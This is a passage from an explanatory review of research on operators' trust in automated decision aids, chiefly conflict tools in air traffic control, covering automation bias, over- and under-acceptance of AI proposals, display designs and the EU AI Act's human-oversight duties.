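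Trust therefore seems to have depended more on what operators could see of the pump's performance than on the performance itself. A conflict aid that keeps switching between two headings might lose more trust than one that always proposes turns that are slightly too large. The evidence is thin, because only nine participants remained after Lee excluded three whose plants had crashed. Behaviour also varied greatly between these small studies, with participants using the automatic pump 12 percent of the time in the original experiment and 64 and 27 percent in the replications.

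The replications also differ from the original study on what trust is based on at first. Muir and Moray found that the best predictor of early trust was faith, the expectation that the pump would cope with future conditions. In Lee's studies it was dependability. That would support the view that trust comes from performance, but the questionnaire makes it hard to tell. For dependability, participants rated how far they could count on the pump to do its job, and for overall trust, how far they trusted the pump. Answers to such similar questions would correlate strongly whatever trust is based on.

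John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tracked trust from trial to trial while a similar plant developed faults. The effects of both brief and continuing faults were spread over several trials. Lee and Moray modelled this process with an equation, and a much simplified version shows why the effect of a fault lasts:

trust now = c × trust last time + (1 − c) × usual trust − drop

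The drop is zero unless a fault occurs, and c is the share of the last rating that carries over. Suppose an operator's usual trust is 8 out of 10, a fault lowers trust by 4 points and c is 0.5. Trust falls to 4 in the trial with the fault, then rises to 6, 7 and 7.5 in the next three.

This equation would lower trust trial after trial if a fault continued, so a continuing fault needs a more complicated equation. Jieun Lee recounts that Lee and Moray's operators began to regain trust while the fault was still present, although their trust did not return to its earlier level. They had perhaps learned to work around the fault.

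According to Kelly and colleagues, operators in Lee and Moray's model start with a certain level of trust, and after that only their one or two most recent experiences affect it. This counts against the idea that confidence comes from a proven record, because in such a model a fault lowers trust as much after ten thousand good trials as after ten. But the operators in these experiments did not have years of experience with the plant, so the model can't show whether long experience makes trust more durable.

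Transparency may help preserve trust when a fault occurs. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that drivers' trust in an automated car grew with use. Trust dipped after malfunctions and then recovered, but it did not dip when the system was highly transparent. Perhaps a driver who knows why the system failed can treat the failure as a specific limitation rather than a reason to doubt everything else the car does.

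### Which errors cost the most trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined the results of 30 studies that compared conditions or groups. Factors related to the automation changed trust by 0.53 standard deviations on average, and factors related to the person by 0.49. The difference was larger in 16 correlational studies, where the average correlations with trust were .41 for the automation and .16 for the person (about 17 and 3 percent of the variation in trust). These results show that the system itself matters, but the system includes its display as well as its reliability, so the averages do not show that proven performance affects trust more than explanation does.

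Systems with the same overall reliability can also make different kinds of errors. Earlier experiments had linked false alarms to lower compliance and misses to lower reliance, but researchers did not know whether this was simply because one kind of error was easier to notice. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (February 2026), Jackson, Sato and colleagues made the two equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people in their experiment monitored simulated drones with help from a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms.

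Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts, but they affected behaviour differently. Participants complied more with alerts from the miss-prone aid and relied more on the aid prone to false alarms when it gave no alert. Raising an aid's alert threshold to reduce false alarms usually increases misses. The experiment suggests that this would change which of the aid's signals operators act on, without necessarily making them trust it more.

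Misses and false alarms may not reduce trust equally when their consequences differ. Kelly and colleagues describe a small air traffic simulation in which trust was lower after the aid missed a conflict than after it gave a false alarm. The experimenters attributed this to the more serious consequences of a miss. A missed conflict could lead to deaths, whereas a false alarm takes up some of the controller's attention.

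The size of an error also affects trust. Muir found that trust fell further as faults grew larger, but medical staff in another study doubted a diagnostic system only when its errors were large. The researchers suspected that the staff were deferring to an "expert" system. If so, a good reputation can keep trust steady through minor errors that should have prompted a check.

It is less clear whether one bad component makes operators distrust the rest. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, distrust spread between two functions of the same pump but not to independent components. However, in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) found that people monitoring two drones at once trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other was unreliable. The participants had to manage a collision-avoidance aid at the same time, so they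 may have had little attention left to judge each drone separately. Busy controllers could have the same difficulty with several aids on one screen.

### What Spanish controllers wanted from two prototypes

The European research project TAPAS tested two machine-learning systems with operational staff from ENAIRE, which runs Spain's air traffic control. Each system operated at three levels of automation. People initiated every action at the two lower levels, while at the highest level the system acted and people monitored it.

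One prototype planned the next day's air traffic. It identified hotspots, where demand exceeded 110 percent of a sector's capacity. Every ten minutes of the simulated day, a reinforcement-learning program then decided whether to hold each flight on the ground for up to ten more minutes. A decision tree that imitated the program explained its decisions by giving arguments for both the chosen action and the alternative. Staff spent one day learning to use the tools and two days testing them on some of Madrid's busiest traffic of 2019.

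The other prototype helped controllers resolve conflicts. It looked ten minutes ahead and, every 30 seconds, worked out possible changes of altitude, course or speed, or a direct route to a later waypoint. It did not explain how it reached its decisions. A table showed which aircraft were in conflict, when they would be closest and how serious the conflict was, along with a ranked list of possible instructions. Controllers tested it for three days in two high-altitude sectors near Madrid.

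The flow managers said the planning tool gave them too much information. They would not consult its step-by-step account of a solution during operations, although they thought it would probably be useful in training and certification. Controllers using the other prototype tended to accept solutions they disagreed with, as long as these solved the conflict. They said they often had so little time that more information would not necessarily have helped them understand the situation. They wanted to see one solution by default, with the option to look for others.

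Valle and colleagues concluded that users need to trust the system more than they need explanations. They also concluded that people have neither the time nor the ability to understand complex solutions in real time, and that trust builds slowly but can disappear quickly after a bad failure. Cordero's *Explainability and Trust*, a presentation of the project's results, reaches similar main conclusions but gives explanations a larger role. It concludes that users need to build trust beforehand and that explanations of the system's behaviour help them do so, mainly during certification and training.

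These conclusions fit what controllers said in other studies, but the simulations support them only modestly. Valle and colleagues relied on observation, questionnaires and discussions, and do not say how many people took part. They did not compare the same system with and without explanations. Three days is too short to observe how trust develops over the long term, so their conclusion about this must rest largely on what the participants and researchers already believed.

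Users especially valued seeing the effect of a solution before deciding whether to adopt it, so the results do not show that controllers can do without transparency. For the proposed 15-degree turn, they would see that aircraft A will pass 7.1 miles from aircraft B. This tells them what the system is doing, but not how it chose the turn. TAPAS therefore supports showing outcomes over explaining algorithms, at least while controllers are handling live traffic.

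When the researchers made the conflict prototype malfunction at the highest level of automation, the controllers noticed and took over every time. Valle and colleagues had expected this from well-trained controllers. But the controllers worried that people who only monitored would lose their skills and be unable to take over safely in a complex situation. If they are right, operators may become less able to deal with a failure the longer a system performs well.

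### How British controllers learn where a tool fails

Working controllers have much longer to get to know their tools. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed two British operations rooms and simulator training and spoke with 12 controllers. The work was part of Project Bluebird, which develops AI agents for air traffic control with NATS, the main British provider.

The controllers work in "watches", groups that share a shift pattern. When an aircraft moves into another sector, the two controllers involved agree on its heading and altitude, and failing to hand it over as agreed counts as bad controlling. Over time, the members of a watch learn to trust one another's skills. They also share tips about their tools, and different watches use the same tool in different ways.

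One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts one tool flagged were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another judged that about 90 percent of what a tool did was "spot on", and had learned from experience where to be cautious. Procter and Rouncefield call these patterns of higher and lower confidence "trust contours". They argue that an AI tool can be useful without being perfectly reliable, as long as controllers can recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

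These accounts differ from the anecdotal evidence that controllers either trust a tool completely or not at all. Both could be true if controllers first decide whether a tool is worth using, and then learn which of its alerts to ignore. The fieldwork also shows why a single reliability figure is a poor summary of a tool's record. If half of a tool's alerts are false, a controller who knows only that figure has to check every alert, but one who knows that most false alerts involve climbing aircraft can still make good use of the tool.

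Learning from colleagues also has risks. Lee and See cite research in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slowdown. Operators on a watch could similarly pass on too favourable an opinion of an aid.

Controllers also need to see a pattern in a tool's errors. Procter and Rouncefield therefore want AI agents to be transparent enough for controllers to connect the agents' behaviour with the circumstances. This may be harder with a learned model than with an older tool, because the model can produce different proposals for two conflicts that look alike to a controller.

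*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, from the same project, reports sessions in which controllers watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules and does not plan beyond its next instruction. Falcon optimises plans for many aircraft together, and the display showed these plans as lines on the map. Controllers found Hawk easier to understand than Falcon. They appreciated seeing Falcon's complete plans, but one said it was "a lot to interpret".

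The researchers describe seeing how the agents made decisions as an essential foundation for trust, but it was not enough, because controllers also expected the agents to be professionally competent. Controllers could not understand why Hawk was still steering one aircraft when a competent controller would have let the aircraft resume its own navigation. One controller said they grew more negative each time they saw an agent fail to plan early for a pair of aircraft.

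The fieldwork helps explain why safety alone did not satisfy the controllers. Once an aircraft is safe, they try to issue few instructions and get it through the sector quickly. An agent that never lets two aircraft get too close can still issue too many instructions and move aircraft through too slowly. Because the controllers only watched, these preliminary findings show how they form an opinion of an agent, but not whether they would accept its proposals.

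Formal assessment could give controllers evidence of an agent's competence before they work with it. In a 2026 conference paper, Carvell and colleagues, also from Project Bluebird, describe testing AI agents under a regulated assessment framework. If the assessors examined the qualities that controllers look for in one another, the results would be more informative than a percentage of conflicts solved.

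### Rare failures and changed models

A short calculation shows how little a good record says about unusual traffic. Suppose an aid has made *n* proposals without a failure, and its failures are independent and equally likely each time. The highest failure rate compatible with that record, at 95 percent confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Proposals without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
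|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

If only six of an aid's 3,000 clean proposals involved storms, the controller has good evidence about ordinary traffic but almost none about storms. An aid that failed in a third of storms would still have about a 9 percent chance of making six clean storm proposals in a row. The overall figure of 0.1 percent doesn't reflect this gap in the evidence.

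One controller also cannot gather enough experience to rule out rare failures. At 60 proposals a shift and 200 shifts a year, it would take 25 years to see 300,000 proposals. A hundred controllers could see that many in three months if their employer pooled the results. This is a strong reason to rely on organisations as well as personal experience. Organisations can also simulate thousands of storms and deliberately break the system, but they can test only the situations they think of. Lee and See warn that trust based on rules and categories can collapse in abnormal conditions, because the usual assurances no longer apply.

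A system's performance record in one place may not apply in another. The TAPAS team trained its conflict prototype on traffic from Barcelona's sectors and then tried it in Madrid's. Cordero asks more generally how far a system trained on one dataset remains valid in a different context. A developer can find out only by testing the system there.

Updates cause a similar problem even when the aid stays where it is. Suppose an update raises an aid's reliability from 95 to 97 percent by fixing its errors near storms, but introduces a few errors in ordinary crossing conflicts. Controllers who have learned to check storm proposals and accept the others will now check the wrong ones. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the people who use it perform worse, because it no longer errs where they expect.

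Regulators generally require organisations to reassess significant changes. Under a 2017 European regulation on air traffic services, a provider that plans to change its equipment, procedures or staffing arrangements must notify its authority, assess whether the service will remain safe, and specify how it will monitor safety afterwards. A retrained model would presumably count as such a change. EASA's Issue 02 concept paper covers only models whose learning has finished before approval, so it does not address the harder case of a model that keeps learning in service.

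The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system, such as a safety component in an electricity network. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration allows makers of medical AI to get planned changes, and the methods for testing them, authorised in advance. These arrangements let developers improve a system without repeating the review for each change, but clinicians may then be using a model that differs from the one they learned to trust.

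Testing the new version does not by itself correct what operators expect of it. European licensing rules provide for conversion training when the safety assessment of a change finds that controllers need it. This training could replay recent conflicts on which the old and new models of a conflict aid disagree. Controllers would then see where their experience no longer applies before relying on the aid in live traffic.

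## The view that the goal is well-placed acceptance, not more acceptance

Suppose a control centre redesigns the display of its conflict aid, and controllers who used to accept 80 percent of the proposals now accept 95 percent. If 90 of every 100 proposals are right, and acceptance rises equally for right and wrong ones, controllers now reject 4.5 right proposals per hundred instead of 18. They also accept 9.5 wrong ones instead of eight. The new display prevents 13.5 needless rejections and lets through 1.5 extra errors, so it does more good than harm only if an accepted error is less than nine times as harmful as a needless rejection. For an aid with reliability r, the condition is:

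harm of an accepted error ÷ harm of a needless rejection < r ÷ (1 − r)

A controller who rejects a good turn usually loses a few seconds and issues another one, but one who accepts a bad turn may bring two aircraft dangerously close, which most people would consider far more than nine times worse. On the fourth view, a designer therefore learns little from a rise in acceptance without separate counts of the right and wrong proposals.

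*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. The human-AI teams were no more accurate than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

### How operators come to accept wrong proposals

An operator who accepts a wrong proposal may not have looked at the evidence against it, or may have seen it and discounted it. Complacency is the usual name for poor monitoring of a system that seems to be working. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, traces both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. Complacency occurs when operators have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A controller talking to six pilots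 while an aid checks for conflicts will tend to concentrate on the pilots.

Operators who trust an aid can reasonably turn their attention elsewhere until the aid fails. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers an aid that flagged conflicts several minutes ahead. When the aid failed near the end of the simulation, fewer controllers detected the conflict than when they worked without it.

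Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the aid has flagged nothing, and errors of commission, in which the operator carries out a wrong proposal. The information that would expose the error is often on the screen. Suppose the aid proposes a right turn for aircraft A, but a third aircraft is climbing towards the path A would then take. The controller may not look for other traffic, or may see the third aircraft and assume that the aid has allowed for it. A brighter symbol would help only with the first mistake.

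The review found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. It concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. These findings cast doubt on the view that experience teaches operators when to trust a system. A controller who has worked with a reliable aid for years can still miss its first serious failure.

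Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that complacency is often the wrong diagnosis, because people may be making complicated judgements under uncertainty. Suppose an aid is right 95 percent of the time, and a controller who checks its proposals quickly doubts 70 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the controller will doubt 35 wrong ones and 190 right ones, so 84 percent of the doubted proposals are right. A controller who learns from this to ignore such doubts is reasoning sensibly from the record, but will accept every wrong proposal. Telling that controller to be more vigilant would achieve little without a better way of checking.

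### Counting the wrong advice that people accept

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions and rejected right ones. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. They presented the figures as an AI's but had prepared them themselves to control the errors. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

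The extra work made participants accept more wrong figures and reject fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was 68 percent with the extra work and 66 percent without it, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that controlled for participants' characteristics. The paper's abstract and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) both stress the accepted wrong figures but don't mention the fall in rejections of right ones. The report cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias.

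A conflict aid creates a similar imbalance if the controller can accept a turn with one click but must work out another solution after rejecting it. The effect on accuracy would depend on the aid's reliability. In the experiment, four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong. With an aid that is nearly always right, the same change in behaviour would increase the number of correct decisions, but controllers would also accept more of the rare dangerous proposals.

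The high error rate also makes another finding harder to interpret, that people with unfavourable attitudes to AI were more accurate. They rejected more figures, including correct ones, which is a good strategy when most figures are wrong. With a reliable aid, the same scepticism might make them less accurate.

Participants caught 82 percent of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of figures that broke the reporting rules. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth did not improve accuracy. Trying harder may not help people who lack the knowledge to recognise an error.

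*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clinicians would accept fewer of an AI's errors if it withheld its doubtful predictions. The study gave 259 American clinicians nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and each condition had its own treatment. Clinicians treated the first three patients unaided. For the remaining six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while the other 134 saw a version that withheld some predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

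The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, to imitate an imperfect filter. The table covers only the diagnoses they selected for withholding.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | All predictions shown | Selected predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
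| Untreated when the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points. Withholding them brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level, but clinicians still failed to give necessary treatment more often than they had without the AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although each had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The test also favoured withholding, because a system in actual use has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong without access to the correct diagnosis.

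A conflict aid that withholds a doubtful proposal could cause the same misunderstanding, because controllers normally take its silence to mean there is no conflict. The aid would at least need to show that it had detected a conflict and could not recommend a solution.

### Faster responses and weaker awareness

An aid can improve operators' results while making them less able to catch its errors. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 48 volunteers, mostly students, dealt with faults in a simulated chemical plant, 25 with an AI aid and 23 without. The aid used a probabilistic model of the plant to diagnose the fault and choose an action, and a reinforcement-learning program to refine the setting. For a valve fault that lowered the pressure in a tank, for example, the model recommended a nitrogen flow of four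 to seven cubic metres an hour, and the program proposed 5.6. If the program's figure fell outside the model's range, the aid used the model's recommendation.

The group with the aid responded faster and performed better in two of the three scenarios. According to the abstract, the aid also reduced workload, but the detailed results are weaker. Participants with the aid reported less frustration, while their ratings of mental demand, effort and overall workload did not differ significantly from the other group's. Their heart rates were lower, but the difference was only borderline significant.

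After each scenario, participants rated their own situation awareness, or how well they understood the plant's state and where it was heading. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but the group with the aid scored worse on awareness questions asked during the scenarios. Participants using the aid may therefore have lost track of the plant without realising it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that these participants relied too much on the aid, whereas people who follow written procedures take longer but understand more. They suggest using the aid when time is short and the procedures when it is not.

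Weaker awareness would do little harm as long as the aid was right. Its first diagnosis sometimes needed correcting, but none of the three scenarios included a recommendation that stayed wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether these participants would have accepted more errors. Experienced operators might also stay more aware of the plant's state than the students did.

### Making operators decide first

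One way to keep operators thinking is to have them decide before they see the proposal, as researchers do when they measure changes of mind. For aircraft A and B, the display would highlight the pair but show the aid's proposed turn only after the controller had entered a solution. The controller could carry on if the two solutions agreed, and otherwise would see both on the screen and have a specific disagreement to resolve. Milder versions show the proposal after a short delay or make the operator wait before moving on.

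Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. The designs reduced over-acceptance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, describe the same trade-off in their review of earlier work. They add that people get no help from the AI while making their first decision, which removes much of the reason for having it.

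If a controller handles 60 proposals a shift and needs 20 seconds to work out each solution, deciding first takes 20 minutes in total. That may be acceptable over a whole shift, but conflicts do not arrive at even intervals, and 20 seconds may be too long when three arrive together. The method also works poorly with an aid that copies the controller's own style, because the aid's solution would often match the controller's whether or not they were sound.

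### Supporting a decision without recommending one

Another approach is to help operators assess options without choosing one for them. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, calls his version "evaluative AI". A controller considering a right turn for A would ask the aid for evidence for and against it. The aid would show that the turn would leave 7.1 miles between A and B, but would lengthen A's route and bring it closer to a third aircraft. The controller could then ask about a left turn or a climb, and the aid would provide evidence on each without ranking them. GridOptions, the tool for grid operators, follows a similar principle.

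Zhang and colleagues class Miller's proposal as a concept, so its effect on accepted errors is still uncertain, but its drawbacks are easier to foresee. Reading evidence on several options takes longer than reading one heading, and the operator still depends on the system to select the evidence. If the aid has no data on the third aircraft, it will leave that aircraft out of the evidence against the turn.

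Zhang and colleagues describe a tool by Lindvall and colleagues that directs pathologists to parts of an image that may contain a tumour, without showing the model's prediction for them. The developers set it to flag many harmless regions to avoid missing a dangerous one. The pathologist makes the judgement but spends less time searching a huge image.

Zhang and colleagues applied the approach to pilots who have to divert to another airport. Airlines train pilots to gather facts, list options and weigh risks before they decide. A recommendation encourages them to work backwards, starting with the suggested airport and looking for reasons to reject it. The researchers wanted a system that would help pilots work forwards instead.

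Thirty-two professional pilots took part, all but two of them first officers, with eight in each of four groups. The first group had a plain table of nearby airports. The second had the same table, plus up to three recommendations when an emergency occurred. The third had continuous support, which never recommended an airport. During normal flight, this support coloured possible problems such as a wet runway, and it adjusted the colours in an emergency. The fourth group had continuous support followed by recommendations.

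Each pilot flew three simulated flights. On the third, a power failure closed Hamburg airport, and the systems that gave recommendations ranked Hanover first. Hanover was the usual alternative, but other flights bound for Hamburg would also go there, and these systems did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table. They counted pilots as over-relying if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

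| Version of the system | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Pilots did best with no AI, but only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that recommendations can stop pilots from thinking of something the system has missed. It is much weaker evidence that continuous support solves the problem, since a difference between six and four pilots out of eight could easily be chance.

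Continuous support could also bias pilots without recommending anything. The system coloured slightly wet runways red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots with the plain table treated the wet runway as unimportant. Many of those with coloured cells found the red hard to ignore, even when they knew it did not matter.

The help saved time on some flights. After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table, those with continuous support 99 seconds faster, and those with both 119 seconds faster. When a passenger had a heart attack, the group with both decided 82 seconds faster than the group with recommendations alone, though this result fell short of the usual threshold for significance. Many pilots in the faster group had already thought about where to go, and the recommendation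 confirmed their plan. After the airport closure, when nobody was in a hurry, decision times did not differ significantly.

Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All pilots accepted the coloured hints in principle, although some disagreed with particular ones. The main drawback of continuous support is that pilots have to attend to the system during normal flight, and their preparation can go unused. On the third flight, pilots had mostly prepared for an urgent landing but instead needed an airport near Hamburg.

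### What Article 14 requires

European law adopts part of this view. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. With the same limits of appropriateness and proportionality, overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

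A reject button formally satisfies the duty to allow overrides, even if it gives controllers only the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues warn about. The duty concerning automation bias is similarly weak, because a warning in the manual will do little if instructions do not prevent the bias, as the 2010 review concluded. A provider could offer better evidence by testing the system with deliberate errors and reporting how many the operators accepted.

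These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply, and left the duty of human oversight unchanged. AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices, has until August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes mainly gave the EU more time.

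The Act's requirements apply to air traffic control through aviation law rather than through the list of uses in Annex III, which is why EASA is preparing its own specifications. Controllers already have the right to override an aid because they are responsible for separation, so the specifications' provisions on detecting errors will probably matter more than those on overriding.

### The cost of refusing good advice

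Critics of this view worry that a campaign against over-acceptance will lead operators to reject sound proposals. A clinician who dismisses a correct warning of pneumonia may leave a patient without antibiotics, and Jabbour and colleagues note that missed treatment may do more harm than unnecessary treatment in acute respiratory failure. A grid operator who rejects a sound switching plan may have to pay power stations to change their output. Under-acceptance may also be the more common problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-acceptance more often than over-acceptance, though with large differences between contexts.

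People sometimes refuse good advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants with a reason to care how they appeared to others followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the recommendations were 85 percent accurate, but the answers they gave instead were right only about 25 percent of the time. A controller who wants to look competent to colleagues could make the same mistake, and telling controllers to be more sceptical would give them an excuse for it.

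Help from an AI can also be worth having when people accept some of its errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI improved pathology decisions overall despite an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, with no significant change on those it got wrong. The paper treats this difference as a sign of over-reliance, but people who gain on some questions without losing significantly on the others are better off with the help.

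Checking also becomes less worthwhile as an aid improves. Suppose a 15-second check exposes 60 percent of wrong proposals but leads the controller to refuse 3 percent of right ones. The table shows the results of checking 1,000 proposals.

| Result of checking every proposal | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals caught | 60 of 100 | 6 of 10 |
| Right proposals refused | 27 of 900 | about 30 of 990 |
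| Checking time per error caught | about 4 minutes | about 42 minutes |

With the better aid, the controller rejects about five correct proposals for every wrong one caught. That might still be worthwhile if each error could cause a collision, but a controller in heavy traffic may not have 15 seconds to spare, and spending time on one proposal leaves less for other aircraft.

Supporters of well-placed acceptance can reply that operators should check selectively. Suppose half of the better aid's errors come from the 5 percent of its proposals that involve storms. If the controller checks only those 50 proposals, they catch three of the five errors in 12.5 minutes, or about four minutes per error caught. To do this, the controller has to know where errors are likely, either from experience with the aid or from displayed confidence that matches the aid's record. The other five errors, in ordinary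 traffic, would go unchecked.

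## Does confidence predict what operators accept?

Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley had already named workload and risk as other influences, and warned that large differences between individuals make automation use hard to predict. A control centre that surveyed its controllers' confidence in the conflict aid might therefore be unable to forecast how often each of them would follow it. Designers who try to earn operators' confidence usually assume that confident operators will accept more proposals. In a 1989 paper that Patton cites, Thomas Sheridan suggested that dependence can instead lead to trust, because people want to trust what they depend on.

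### How closely trust and acceptance go together

Patton found 14 articles that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence by what people did. Dependence could mean following an alert, doing nothing while the system was silent, or switching the automation on. The correlations between trust and dependence ranged from −.23 to .71, with a weighted mean of about .15. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so trust explained about 2 percent of the differences in dependence between people. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, likewise concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

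Suppose a supervisor knows only that one controller trusts the aid more than average, and guesses that this controller also accepts more proposals than average. If trust and acceptance correlate at .15, the guess would be right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An experiment on ship navigation found a correlation of .45, which would raise that to only about 65 percent.

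The average correlation is small however one calculates it. Patton's dissertation gives .15 in the results but .13 and .11 elsewhere, and weighting the 25 listed correlations by their numbers of participants gives about .165. One study by Chien and colleagues accounts for half the total weight, apparently because the same 360 people count more than once. Without it, the weighted average falls to about .10. Another study gave a figure for a significant correlation with one kind of dependence but not for a nonsignificant one, so the average is probably slightly too high.

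The range of correlations is less informative than their average. The highest, .71, comes from six people in Muir and Moray's pasteurisation experiments, and another group of six gave −.16. With so few people, an observed correlation of .71 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −.24 to .97. Leaving out both groups hardly changes the weighted average because such small groups get little weight.

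The correlations also varied somewhat with the kind of behaviour. All nine correlations with reliance on a system's silence were positive, averaging .21. The ten with compliance ranged from −.22 to .45 and averaged .13. Accepting a turn proposed by a conflict aid is a form of compliance, so the weaker and less consistent results are the relevant ones here.

Imprecise measurement weakens observed correlations, but the true correlation here is probably still not strong. If 80 percent of the variation in trust scores and 60 percent of the variation in acceptance counts were genuine, and the rest were noise, an observed correlation of .15 would correspond to a true one of about .22. Trust would still explain less than 5 percent of the differences in acceptance between people.

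The timing of the ratings is a more serious problem when researchers ask about trust only once, after the task. A controller might accept 90 percent of proposals in the first half-hour, see the aid suggest a bad turn, and accept only 40 percent in the next half-hour. A final rating of 4 out of 10 would describe the second period fairly well, but the researcher would compare it with the acceptance rate for the whole hour. Ratings taken before each block of proposals might predict acceptance better.

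Whether trust predicts acceptance may also depend on which part of trust the questionnaire measures. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made a decision, talked to an AI, and could then change their minds. Trust in the AI's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted whether they followed the AI, after controlling for their original position (standardised coefficient .21, p = .040). A questionnaire that mixes beliefs about competence with other feelings about a system could therefore make the relationship between trust in competence and acceptance look weaker than it is.

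### Changes within one operator

A correlation across operators compares different people, so it does not show what happens when the same operator becomes more confident. Suppose three controllers use a conflict aid before and after an update that improves its proposals.

| Controller | Trust and acceptance before | Trust and acceptance after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 out of 10, accepts 80% | 5 out of 10, accepts 85% |
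| B | 6 out of 10, accepts 70% | 7 out of 10, accepts 75% |
| C | 8 out of 10, accepts 60% | 9 out of 10, accepts 65% |

Both before and after the update, the controllers who trust the aid more accept fewer of its proposals. Yet each of the three trusts the aid more after the update and accepts more of its proposals. This could happen if controller A gives cautious ratings but has little time to work out other solutions, while controller C thinks highly of the aid but even more highly of their own judgement.

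In experiments that varied an aid's reliability, trust and dependence rose together. Patton found this pattern consistently in the studies that measured both, and Patton and Wickens added that trust ratings rose about twice as fast as dependence. If both were measured on a scale from 0 to 100, an update to the aid that raised trust by 20 points would raise acceptance by only about 10. A control centre that judged the update from its trust survey would therefore overestimate how much controllers' behaviour would change.

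Combining groups can also produce a misleading correlation. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of .425 between trust and agreement with the AI across all participants. Within the three groups, which saw different explanations or none, the correlations were −.35, −.17 and −.35. This reversal can occur when groups with higher average trust also have higher average agreement, even though more trusting people within each group agree less. The result is odd enough to need replication, but it shows why a pooled correlation is a poor guide to individual behaviour.

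Some researchers have tested whether an aid's reliability affects people's use of it through their trust, a relationship called mediation. Suppose that when an aid's reliability rises from 60 to 90 percent, controllers' trust rises by two points and they accept 20 more proposals per hundred. Suppose also that, at any given level of reliability, each extra point of trust goes with four more accepted proposals per hundred. Trust would then account for eight of the 20 extra acceptances (2 × 4). The other 12 would have other explanations, such as controllers finding fewer faults when they check the proposals.

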